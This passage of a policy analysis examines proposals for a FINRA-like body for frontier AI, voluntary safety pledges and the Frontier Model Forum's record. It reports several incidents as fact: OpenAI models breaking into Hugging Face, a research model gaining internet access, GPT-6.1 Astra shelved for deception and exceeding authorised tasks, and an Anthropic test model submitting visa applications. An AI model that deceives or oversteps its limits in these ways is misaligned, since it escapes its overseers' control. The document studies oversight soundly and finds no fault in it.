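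The public majority on FINRA's board may not last. The board now has 12 seats for the public, 10 for the industry and one for FINRA's chief executive, according to FINRA. On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to approve a smaller board on which industry members would outnumber public ones by one or two. It argues that the old conflict of interest ended when the NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that professional staff rather than members now decide whom to punish. The sale did remove one conflict, but brokers on the board would still help govern the regulator of their own firms. AI developers on the board of an AI regulator would be in the same position.

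### The July proposals

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Hassabis called for a US standards body modelled on FINRA or on a public-private partnership with federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the money. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, and Hassabis told Axios he wanted most of its members to be independent.

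The body would work as follows:

1. It sets thresholds on a group of benchmarks and updates them as models improve. Any model that reaches the thresholds counts as frontier-class, whatever country it comes from and whether or not its developer lets people download it. All other models are exempt.
2. Developers voluntarily submit frontier models for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests each model for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyber attacks and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is at stake.
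4. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a condition of release in the United States.

Developers would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that companies couldn't train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis hoped to have it running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

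The move from voluntary to compulsory testing is the most important part of the plan and also the vaguest. Hassabis wrote that it "could quickly follow" once the tests were "effective and robust", but he didn't say when that would be, how it would be measured or who would decide. The developers would have the most to lose from the change, and if their votes or money gave them enough influence, they could delay it by repeatedly arguing that the tests needed improvement first. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who now runs a safety non-profit, told the press that he understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system.

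Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had proposed their own plans in the preceding weeks. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and the United States to lead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the oversight models they chose.

| | Hassabis | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing body he compares it to | FINRA | The Federal Aviation Administration | The International Atomic Energy Agency |
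| Form | An industry-funded standards body under federal oversight | A federal agency | An international forum led by the United States |
| Main power | Reviews that are voluntary at first and may later decide access to the US market | Blocking a release, from the agency's first day | Certifying companies and countries, with access to models and markets as the reward |

Amodei's agency would have the clearest authority, because it would not depend on any developer's consent. But Congress would have to create it, and it would have to compete with AI companies for staff. The federal government's record on this is poor. The head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its original choice because he had once worked for Anthropic. The law scholar Kevin Frazier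 considers existing government systems unsuited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging developers' safeguards, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

Hassabis's body could pay higher salaries and begin work sooner. Making its tests compulsory would probably still take an Act of Congress, so his plan mostly postpones the political fight. The delay could be useful, since Congress would be voting on tests with a track record, but it could also leave the country with only voluntary tests.

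Altman's proposal addresses a weakness in the other two. A rule about releases in the United States can apply to a foreign company that wants American customers but, as Kahn points out, not to a model that another government builds for its own military. An international forum could at least negotiate with that government. But its main source of leverage would be weak against a country with its own frontier models, which would need American ones less.

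### How the plan lost its federal supervisor

The administration was already considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan was meant to give developers more certainty after the export order against Anthropic and the restricted launch of GPT-5.6. Nobody had decided who would fund the regulator, what tests it would use or how the SEC, which oversees financial markets, would handle AI companies that had not yet gone public.

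Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began holding regular working-group meetings in July. They first wanted a partnership with federal oversight, but the industry could not agree on one and the government's priorities changed, according to Sina's *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局* (2026). A draft executive order would have set up the body, but it did not win enough support within the administration, which had in effect shelved it by the end of the summer.

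The companies went ahead without it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that they hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to Sina, they had approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Krishnan, a former venture capitalist, had advised the White House on AI until June.

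*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) lists three reported functions for the authority: setting standards for pre-release testing, setting standards for incident reporting, and deciding how outside auditors are certified. The reports did not cover what the authority could do to a company that ignored its standards.

Certifying auditors could be useful, because a customer or insurer can't easily tell a thorough AI auditor from a lenient one. But certification alone did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. Changes such as random assignment and central payment made them more truthful, and none of the reports on the Standards Authority mentions any of these changes.

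As of 5 December, the three companies do not seem to have announced a launch, chief executive, further members or rules. OpenAI's confirmation in September that it was working with the other two is still the best public evidence that the project exists, and most details come from unnamed sources. The founders could still give the body stronger powers or abandon the idea.

The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a smaller organisation, has taken a different route to the SEC. On 1 December it announced that it had filed proposed AI safety standards with the agency, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). The standards would require a yearly independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, and public reporting. Stock exchanges are SROs too, so this proposal has a public supervisor from the start. Its coverage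 could be weak, however, because a developer that planned to sell shares could choose another exchange.

### FINRA and its proposed copies compared

| | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | Standards Authority, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes, almost all firms that trade securities for the public | Not at first, but later they must pass its tests to release a frontier model in the US | No |
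| Who approves the rules? | The SEC | Unspecified, though the body has federal oversight | No public authority |
| Inspection | FINRA examines firms and investigates violations | The body tests models with help from federal agencies | Outside auditors, whom the authority certifies |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension and expulsion | None at first, later exclusion from the US market | Unspecified |
| Appeal | Within FINRA, then to the SEC and the courts | Unspecified | Unspecified |
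| Funding | The industry | Mostly the industry | Unspecified |

The Standards Authority has the least in common with FINRA, although the companies reportedly took FINRA as their model. According to a Lawfare article, the FMF differs from a real SRO because it lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. By those criteria, the planned authority would resemble the FMF, but with more ambitious tasks.

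Members could give the authority some power by contract. For example, each company might deposit $100 million and agree to lose part of it if an independent panel found that it had released a model without the required tests. That would be a real penalty, though a modest one for the largest developers. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and a company could refuse to renew it. Binding agreements on when to release products would also increase the antitrust risk.

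A reporting rule may be the easiest to make credible. The authority could require members to report serious incidents within a fixed time and publish the names of members that miss the deadline. The large developers already have to report critical incidents to California, so the extra work would be small. The main benefit would be information about events too minor to meet the state's definition, which is the kind of information the FMF prefers to keep out of formal reporting.

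### Conditions for a body that outsiders could trust

In July, while the federal plan was still under consideration, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy set out what an AI regulator of this kind would need. Nguyen had been the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, Tabassi had advised on AI at the federal standards institute, and Duffy was at the Council on Foreign Relations. They accepted that a body modelled on FINRA could be reasonable but thought its success would depend on decisions that nobody had yet made.

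The most radical condition Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy set in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* limits what AI companies can fund. They would split the work into three parts. Companies would pay for the first, shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, but not for the second, defining what "safe" means. Organisations with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the third, the evaluations. They suggested pairing RAND, which has long experience of classified research, with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

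Standard-writing could be funded without industry money, even if neutral money is scarce. The FMF probably spent less than $2 million on all its programmes in fiscal 2025, which a foundation or government could afford. People outside the companies know less about their models, but standard-writers can consult the companies without taking their money. Large-scale testing is much more expensive, and industry funding is harder to avoid there.

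They would also have each developer commit to several years of both funding and access to its models, including those it used only internally. No developer could withdraw one without the other. This goes further than Hassabis's review in the 30 days before release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, so a 30-day review would have missed at least the first 12 days. Companies can reasonably reply that every additional person with access to an unreleased model makes theft more likely. Testing on the developer's own premises would reduce that danger but make the evaluators somewhat less independent.

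Some findings will be secret for good reason. A body with early access to every frontier model would be an obvious target for spies, and a report on how a model helps to build a weapon could be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues recommend settling three levels of disclosure in advance: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for the government. Intelligence officials could supply information about threats but would not write the tests. The administration has already moved in the other direction on cyber attacks, with a June executive order that calls for a classified government benchmark. Officials could argue that publishing even the subject of a test gives adversaries a hint, which may justify keeping the questions secret but hardly justifies withholding the rating.

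Some proponents want to make evaluation a profession, with stable careers, scholarships in return for service and rules against conflicts of interest. This would take years, but Hassabis wanted a working body in months. Strict conflict rules would also exclude some of the few people who understand frontier models, as they did the federal testing office's first choice. A fixed waiting period before an evaluator joins or judges a company might work better than a permanent ban.

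They acknowledge that a model can change after a test and that good scores on old benchmarks soon become common. They would therefore certify a company's testing process and continuous monitoring, rather than one model on one day, and would state openly that early results are provisional. However, a company with excellent paperwork could earn a certificate while selling an unsafe model. Hassabis's secret tests would check the model itself, so a sensible body would use them as well.

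Finally, they would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups and set aside money to study effects such as loss of privacy. They doubt that the EU or Japan would accept the body's judgements without these measures. Hassabis designed his plan to be narrow and technical. One argument for this is that a board that must also consider jobs and inequality may take longer to decide whether a model can help someone make a virus, though separate panels could prevent the delay. Legislatures and existing agencies could also address privacy and jobs, while few institutions can test a frontier model for biological risks.

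### How much power a private body can hold

A stronger SRO would face a constitutional problem in the United States. Congress generally can't give a private organisation coercive power without supervising how it is used, so a body that can keep a product off the market needs close public supervision. According to the Cato Institute essay, loose supervision lets a private group exercise public power without answering to the public, while tight supervision brings the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

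The essay proposes that specialised private bodies develop tests and audit companies, each overseen by a federal agency that already has expertise in its subject. A cyber body might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and a biology body to the Department of Health and Human Services. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would set a common minimum. Fines, suspensions and orders to withhold a model would remain with a federal agency, or take effect only after prompt agency review.

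This would make it easier for courts to accept the arrangement, but a model that is dangerous in several ways would have to answer to several bodies. Developers might also try to have the most lenient body examine them. And loss of control, which doesn't belong to any traditional agency, could be left out of every body's remit.

The Standards Authority would have no public power to abuse, so it would largely avoid the constitutional problem. For the same reason, it could not stop a release by a company that had never joined.

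### Steele's objections from finance

In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, an article for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, former Treasury official Graham Steele (2026) considers a self-regulatory organization acceptable as one part of AI regulation "but never the entire thing". He wants public oversight to take the lead in deciding when and how companies deploy AI models.

The history of finance supports him. The NASD had detailed rules, compulsory membership and a public supervisor, yet it was lenient with its most powerful members for years. Credit-rating agencies also had a conflict of interest before the 2008 crisis. A board of AI companies judging whether their own products are safe would face similar temptations, with less public supervision than the NASD had.

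Supporters can fairly reply that the July proposal was never for an SRO alone. Hassabis wanted federal oversight, and the companies tried to get it. When the government declined, they could either wait or begin testing on their own, and some independent testing is better than none. California, New York and the EU also already impose duties on large developers, so the Standards Authority would not be the only constraint on them. This reply holds as long as the companies present the authority as a supplement to regulation and don't cite it as a reason for Congress to leave the matter to them.

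Steele also warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Cohere's chief executive made a similar complaint about a cartel. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that a complicated certification process would require, while a new competitor would have to hire them. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would spare most startups, but a challenger would face the full cost just when its model became good enough to compete.

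*Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* offers the best answer to this. Industry can capture any form of regulation, and technology companies already have enormous influence over AI policy through lobbying that the public can't see. A supervised SRO would replace some of that lobbying with a formal process in which the government and outsiders have a defined role. For example, FINRA has requested an industry majority, and the brokers may get it, but they have to make their case to the SEC, and the public can comment. The founders of the Standards Authority, as the press has described it, could give themselves every seat on the board without outside approval.

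## Whether pledges and industry bodies have changed what AI companies do

A broker that breaks FINRA's rules risks a fine or expulsion, whereas AI developers have so far mostly made promises, either to governments or to one another through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). These promises matter only if companies keep them and would have behaved differently without them. Researchers know a fair amount about what companies have published since making their promises, much less about what they have done, and very little about why they did it.

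### The four main pledges

| Pledge | Companies | What an outsider could check | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | Companies join a forum for sharing safety information, report on each major model and reward people who find flaws | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, 20 later | Companies publish a safety framework by February 2025 and explain later changes | Nobody, though companies promise to report on themselves |
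| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Companies hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Each company's auditor and board, with a White House working group on the accord |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | No published list | Little, since the principles are broad | Nobody |

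The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments, most of them loosely worded. Companies agreed, for example, to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than anything on the market in July 2023, so they required little of a company still catching up with GPT-4. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

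They also promised to "establish or join a forum" for developing shared safety standards. Four of the first seven signatories announced the FMF that same month. The government's request may have led them to create it, or they may have written an existing plan into the pledge. Either way, the companies were under government pressure from the start, and that pressure, rather than the FMF, may explain some of what its members did later.

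The Seoul commitments contain the strongest promise of the four pledges. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) requires each company to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless reduced. "In the extreme", a company must not develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the risk below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them. It may also let its approach "evolve", provided it publishes its reasons.

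President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on 29 September 2026. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four layers of control. Each company must monitor its models during training and deployment, empower an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. Two FMF members, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign, but the White House obtained promises from Nvidia and xAI, which are outside the FMF.

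The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have since accepted. Besides hiring an auditor, each company must form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Each will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January. The auditors have no date by which they must finish, so a company could meet every deadline before any auditing had been done.

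A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run its working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system for developers to warn the government of breaches and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's leaders told companies in October that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrections, but they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first formal meeting. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline, according to *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse).

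The value of the audits will depend on terms that the companies have not announced. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed eleven days before the accord, sets out conditions for independence. Under these conditions, no AI company would own or govern its evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. Evaluators would also keep full editorial control and be open about their methods, findings and access. The accord uses the word "independent" but, as reported, sets none of these conditions. A company could therefore satisfy it with an auditor that it chooses and pays, as Gujarat's factories used to do.

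The Dumfries House Principles are the vaguest of the four. King Charles brought AI leaders together in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, drafted ten principles from the talks that followed. Developers are to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep humans in control of them. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories, but the foundation names companies only as participants. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the principles carry no list of signatories. Without one, it is hard to hold any particular company to them.

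### How companies scored on the White House commitments

The two 2026 pledges are too recent to assess. The most detailed study of the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence that each of the 16 signatories had satisfied each one by the end of 2024. They counted only material the companies had published themselves. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

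The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. The table shows how many companies earned the point on each of several indicators.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
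| Take part in a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test models for every kind of danger in the pledge | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies scored well where keeping a promise also helped sales or took almost no effort. A developer gains from advertising its model's abilities whether or not it has promised to report them. A company could earn the point for joining a forum just by belonging to a consortium run by a government institute.

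Companies scored highest on the commitment to label AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92%. Half made no models that produce either, and most of those received full marks because they had nothing to label. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84%, higher than for any other commitment, and most belonged to an industry coalition that maintains a labelling standard. This is a modest success for shared standards, but it came from a different body and concerned a problem much easier to define than whether a model is too dangerous to release.

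Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They also did poorly on the commitment to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, averaging 34%.

### Disclosure and conduct

These scores measure disclosure, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. A company that guards its model weights carefully but publishes nothing about it would get a zero, while one that publishes a security policy its staff ignore would get the point. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly.

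A high score doesn't prove that a company behaved well either. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because the pledge was too vague to support a stricter test.

Disclosure still has some value, because the public can't hold a company to a promise without knowing whether the company kept it. Eight of the companies had no published bounty or similar scheme that earned a point under the commitment on outside reporting. Keeping such a scheme secret would be a poor excuse, since a reward attracts nobody unless people know about it.

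At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute later tested many frontier models, so the report suggests a slow start more than a lasting refusal.

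### What the Seoul pledge produced

The Seoul commitments had a deadline, and many companies responded to it. By September 2024, only four companies had published a safety framework, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). By the following year, twelve had. At least eight of the twenty signatories had still not published one that researchers counted.

The FMF had six members in September 2024, so at least two of them had no framework then. All six had one by May 2025. Each had also signed the Seoul commitments, and so had Cohere and G42, which published frameworks without being members. The commitments' deadline explains better than the FMF does why members and non-members published frameworks at around the same time. The FMF's guidance may have helped its members write their frameworks, but it probably wasn't why most of them did so.

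Companies did better at publishing the safety frameworks they had promised than at making them rigorous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept, often because they relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most used phrases such as "may consider" when describing major steps like a pause.

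Low scores are partly to be expected when a young industry is compared with two old ones. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated what a company would score if it adopted, for each criterion, the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks. It would score 54% overall, three times the median, and 75% on risk governance, where the median is 20%.

An industry body should be well placed to close this gap, because at least one developer already follows each of those practices and members could copy one another. By late 2025, they mostly hadn't. This counts against the FMF, but not heavily, because at least five of the twelve companies were outside it and it had published its longer reports on frameworks only that year.

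Anthropic scored 80% in the White House study, where Wang and colleagues checked for evidence that a company had done what a vague pledge described. It scored 34% when Stelling and colleagues measured its policy against what people expect of a nuclear operator. A company can therefore keep its promises and still fall far short of the practice in other dangerous industries.

### The AI Safety Index

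The Future of Life Institute's latest *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, covers a wider range of conduct. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They relied largely on public policies, research and disclosures, supplemented by a survey.

None of the nine companies graded in the 2026 AI Safety Index did better than a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth about 4. The highest grade in any category was a B+, for information sharing. Companies did worst on existential safety, which includes their plans for preventing a loss of control over advanced AI. The best grade in that category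 was a D+, and six companies failed.

Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and three of the four received failing grades overall. Their safety practices may be as poor as their grades, but reviewers also had less information about them, and a company that ignores a survey may simply care less about its reputation among safety researchers.

### Comparing members with non-members

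The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places in the White House study, averaging 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The Forum's work is only one of several possible explanations for this gap.

Most importantly, the FMF selects its members, and its entry requirements are close to some of the things the study measured. Members would therefore tend to do well on those measures even if the FMF had no effect on what they do.

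The scoring also favoured members directly. Seven companies earned the point for taking part in a forum for sharing information on risks, largely because they belonged to the FMF. Without that indicator, the gap of about 34 points would shrink by roughly three. Another four points of the gap come from the commitment on model weights, for which every non-member scored zero. Some of those companies develop few models of their own, and Wang and colleagues themselves think the commitment suited them poorly.

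The non-members in the study were companies like Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir. They differ from OpenAI and Google in many ways besides membership, including how closely the public watches their models. Mistral and xAI would have been better comparisons, but neither had signed the pledge.

All six FMF members were also among the first seven companies to sign the pledge. The seventh, Inflection, never joined the FMF and scored 36.7%, about the same as several later signatories. This is consistent with membership having mattered, but Inflection is only one company.

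Comparing the founders with Amazon and Meta, which joined ten months later in May 2024, gives slightly better evidence. Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%, while the four founders averaged 78.3%. Longer membership may have raised the founders' scores, or the companies most interested in safety may have been the ones that set up the body. Scores from a single date can't show which explanation is right.

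The safety index does include closer rivals, and its top three companies are all founders of the FMF. But members can also get poor grades. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* placed Meta in the lower group with xAI, DeepSeek and others, a year and a half after Meta joined the FMF.

### Promises that companies rewrote

Published scores show little about what companies do when a promise becomes hard to keep, and one option is to change the promise. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had made frameworks less specific or weaker without a clear justification. They also found that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible update from a retreat, because companies did not always list and explain their changes. Companies had promised in Seoul to provide such explanations.

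Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 is the most important case. Under earlier versions, the company promised to hold back a model, or stop training it, if the model reached a dangerous level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises unconditionally to stop even if others continue. Instead, it committed to publishing regular reports on its models' risks and a roadmap of safety goals.

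Anthropic gave its reasons openly, which kept its Seoul promise to explain changes, but it weakened the commitment that mattered most. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The earlier example of an outsider gaining ground gives this argument some support, but every company in a race can use it to justify continuing.

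Competition and the company's own judgement seem to have prompted the revision. No law required it, and it did not follow a particular accident. It also reflects badly on the industry's joint efforts, because two and a half years after Anthropic helped to found the FMF, its members had made no public agreement that would have let any of them keep a promise to pause without falling behind. Antitrust law was one obstacle, and the FMF never claimed to offer such an agreement, but a strong industry body would be most useful for solving this problem.

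### Pauses and delays in 2026

Later in the year, companies did slow down on several occasions. The reason matters each time, because a pause after an accident is weak evidence of an industry body's influence.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face before the company's first pause, which was a serious warning. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times later reported that staff had raised security concerns months earlier and been ignored. Company emails seen by the newspaper indicated that executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. OpenAI had belonged to the FMF for three years by then, had signed both the White House and Seoul commitments, and had the highest score in Wang and colleagues' study.

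In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Axios reported the pause on 18 August in an article about the company's plan to rewrite its safety rules. The pause came only weeks after the break-in became public, so the break-in is the most plausible cause.

In the next, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes the company's changes. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass one review before it moves from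 research to internal use, and another before release.

An incident clearly prompted this pause, and the changes that followed were more concrete than anything in the pledges. Outside pressure may have made OpenAI respond more firmly, since it faced a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in and the EU had been able to fine developers since August. But no law required OpenAI to stop training, and it does not credit the FMF in its account.

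OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because the company acted on test results before releasing the model. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, ahead of a release planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

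OpenAI stopped that release because of its own standards, as supporters of frontier AI frameworks hope companies will. It also had commercial reasons for caution, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another scandal so soon after the summer's break-in would have been very damaging. OpenAI gave up a product but stayed near the front, releasing a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

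Anthropic's delay is the clearest case of a company acting without an emergency. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

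Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, but Anthropic had had an embarrassing October. One of its test models submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), and this spurred the White House task force's first action. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares and had warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". None of this contradicts Amodei, but it gave the company reasons to look careful in addition to any concern about safety.

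Anthropic's six-week delay probably achieved very little by itself. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A small effect makes sense because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay and its competitors have not stopped. The extra time may still help Anthropic's own security, which the estimate does not measure.

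| Decision | Most likely prompt | Evidence that the FMF played a part |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic weakens its promise to pause, February | Own judgement, under competition | None |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, August | The Hugging Face break-in | None |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models, September | A model's access to the internet | None |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Its own alignment tests | None |
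| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | Own judgement | None |

The last column should be read with some caution because the FMF's influence could be indirect, for instance if specialists at OpenAI learned from other members how to test for deception. The pending lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow down also gives companies a legal reason to describe any delay as their own decision.

### The strongest evidence for the FMF

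The FMF's best-documented effect is on information sharing among its members. Press reports of the distillation case support the FMF's account that members have used the 2025 agreement to share material they would not have published. They probably would not have shared it on the same scale without a body to negotiate the legal terms.

Developers' own reports show that they use the Virology Capabilities Test, which is firmer evidence than the Frontier Model Forum's general statement that sharing information improved its members' safety. But SecureBio built the test, so the Forum's contribution to it is harder to isolate than its contribution to the sharing agreement.

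Neither example shows that a member delayed a profitable release, or spent much more on safeguards, because of the FMF. Its defenders can fairly argue that a body with a few million dollars and no power over its members should be judged by a lower standard. If it helps one company fix a jailbreak a week earlier, it may well be worth its fees. But there is no public evidence that it changes members' major decisions when they are under commercial pressure.

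### How researchers could settle the question

Researchers would learn most by comparing the same companies before and after they joined, alongside similar companies that did not join. In an invented example, Amazon and Meta raise their scores on some measure of safety testing from 40 to 60 in the year after joining, while similar companies outside the FMF go from 35 to 50. The members gain 20 points and the others 15, so membership could explain about 5 points rather than the full 20.

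Wang and colleagues released the references behind their scores, so another team could try to work out what each company had disclosed by April 2024, just before the two joined the FMF. Two companies would still be too few for a firm conclusion, and the FMF has announced no new member since. Laws are also making the comparison harder. California has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, so a company that improves its framework now may be doing so to comply with the law.

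Researchers could learn more from internal records than from scores. The most convincing evidence would be a record of a decision to postpone a launch in which staff cited an FMF warning or threshold, when no law or incident was forcing the company to delay. The FMF could also ask members which practices they had changed after each of its papers and publish the answers, so that a member that had changed nothing would have to admit it to the others.

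Evaluators working inside companies could check such statements. Signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter want these evaluators to examine training, deployment and safeguards as well as the models themselves. Six companies are due to hire auditors by 31 December. Those auditors could begin this work if their contracts let them ask why a company adopted a control as well as whether it works.

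## What self-regulation achieved in chemicals, nuclear power and other industries

The FMF has six members and has been active for about three years, so researchers have little to measure. Older industries provide better evidence. Large American chemical plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987, so researchers could compare companies inside an industry programme with companies outside it. Nuclear operators have been inspecting one another's plants since 1980.

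### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, because most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies. Between 1980 and 1990, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

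The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the 1990s.

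King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether peer pressure and shared know-how make members of such a programme improve faster than other companies, or whether companies join to improve their reputation and then make less effort.

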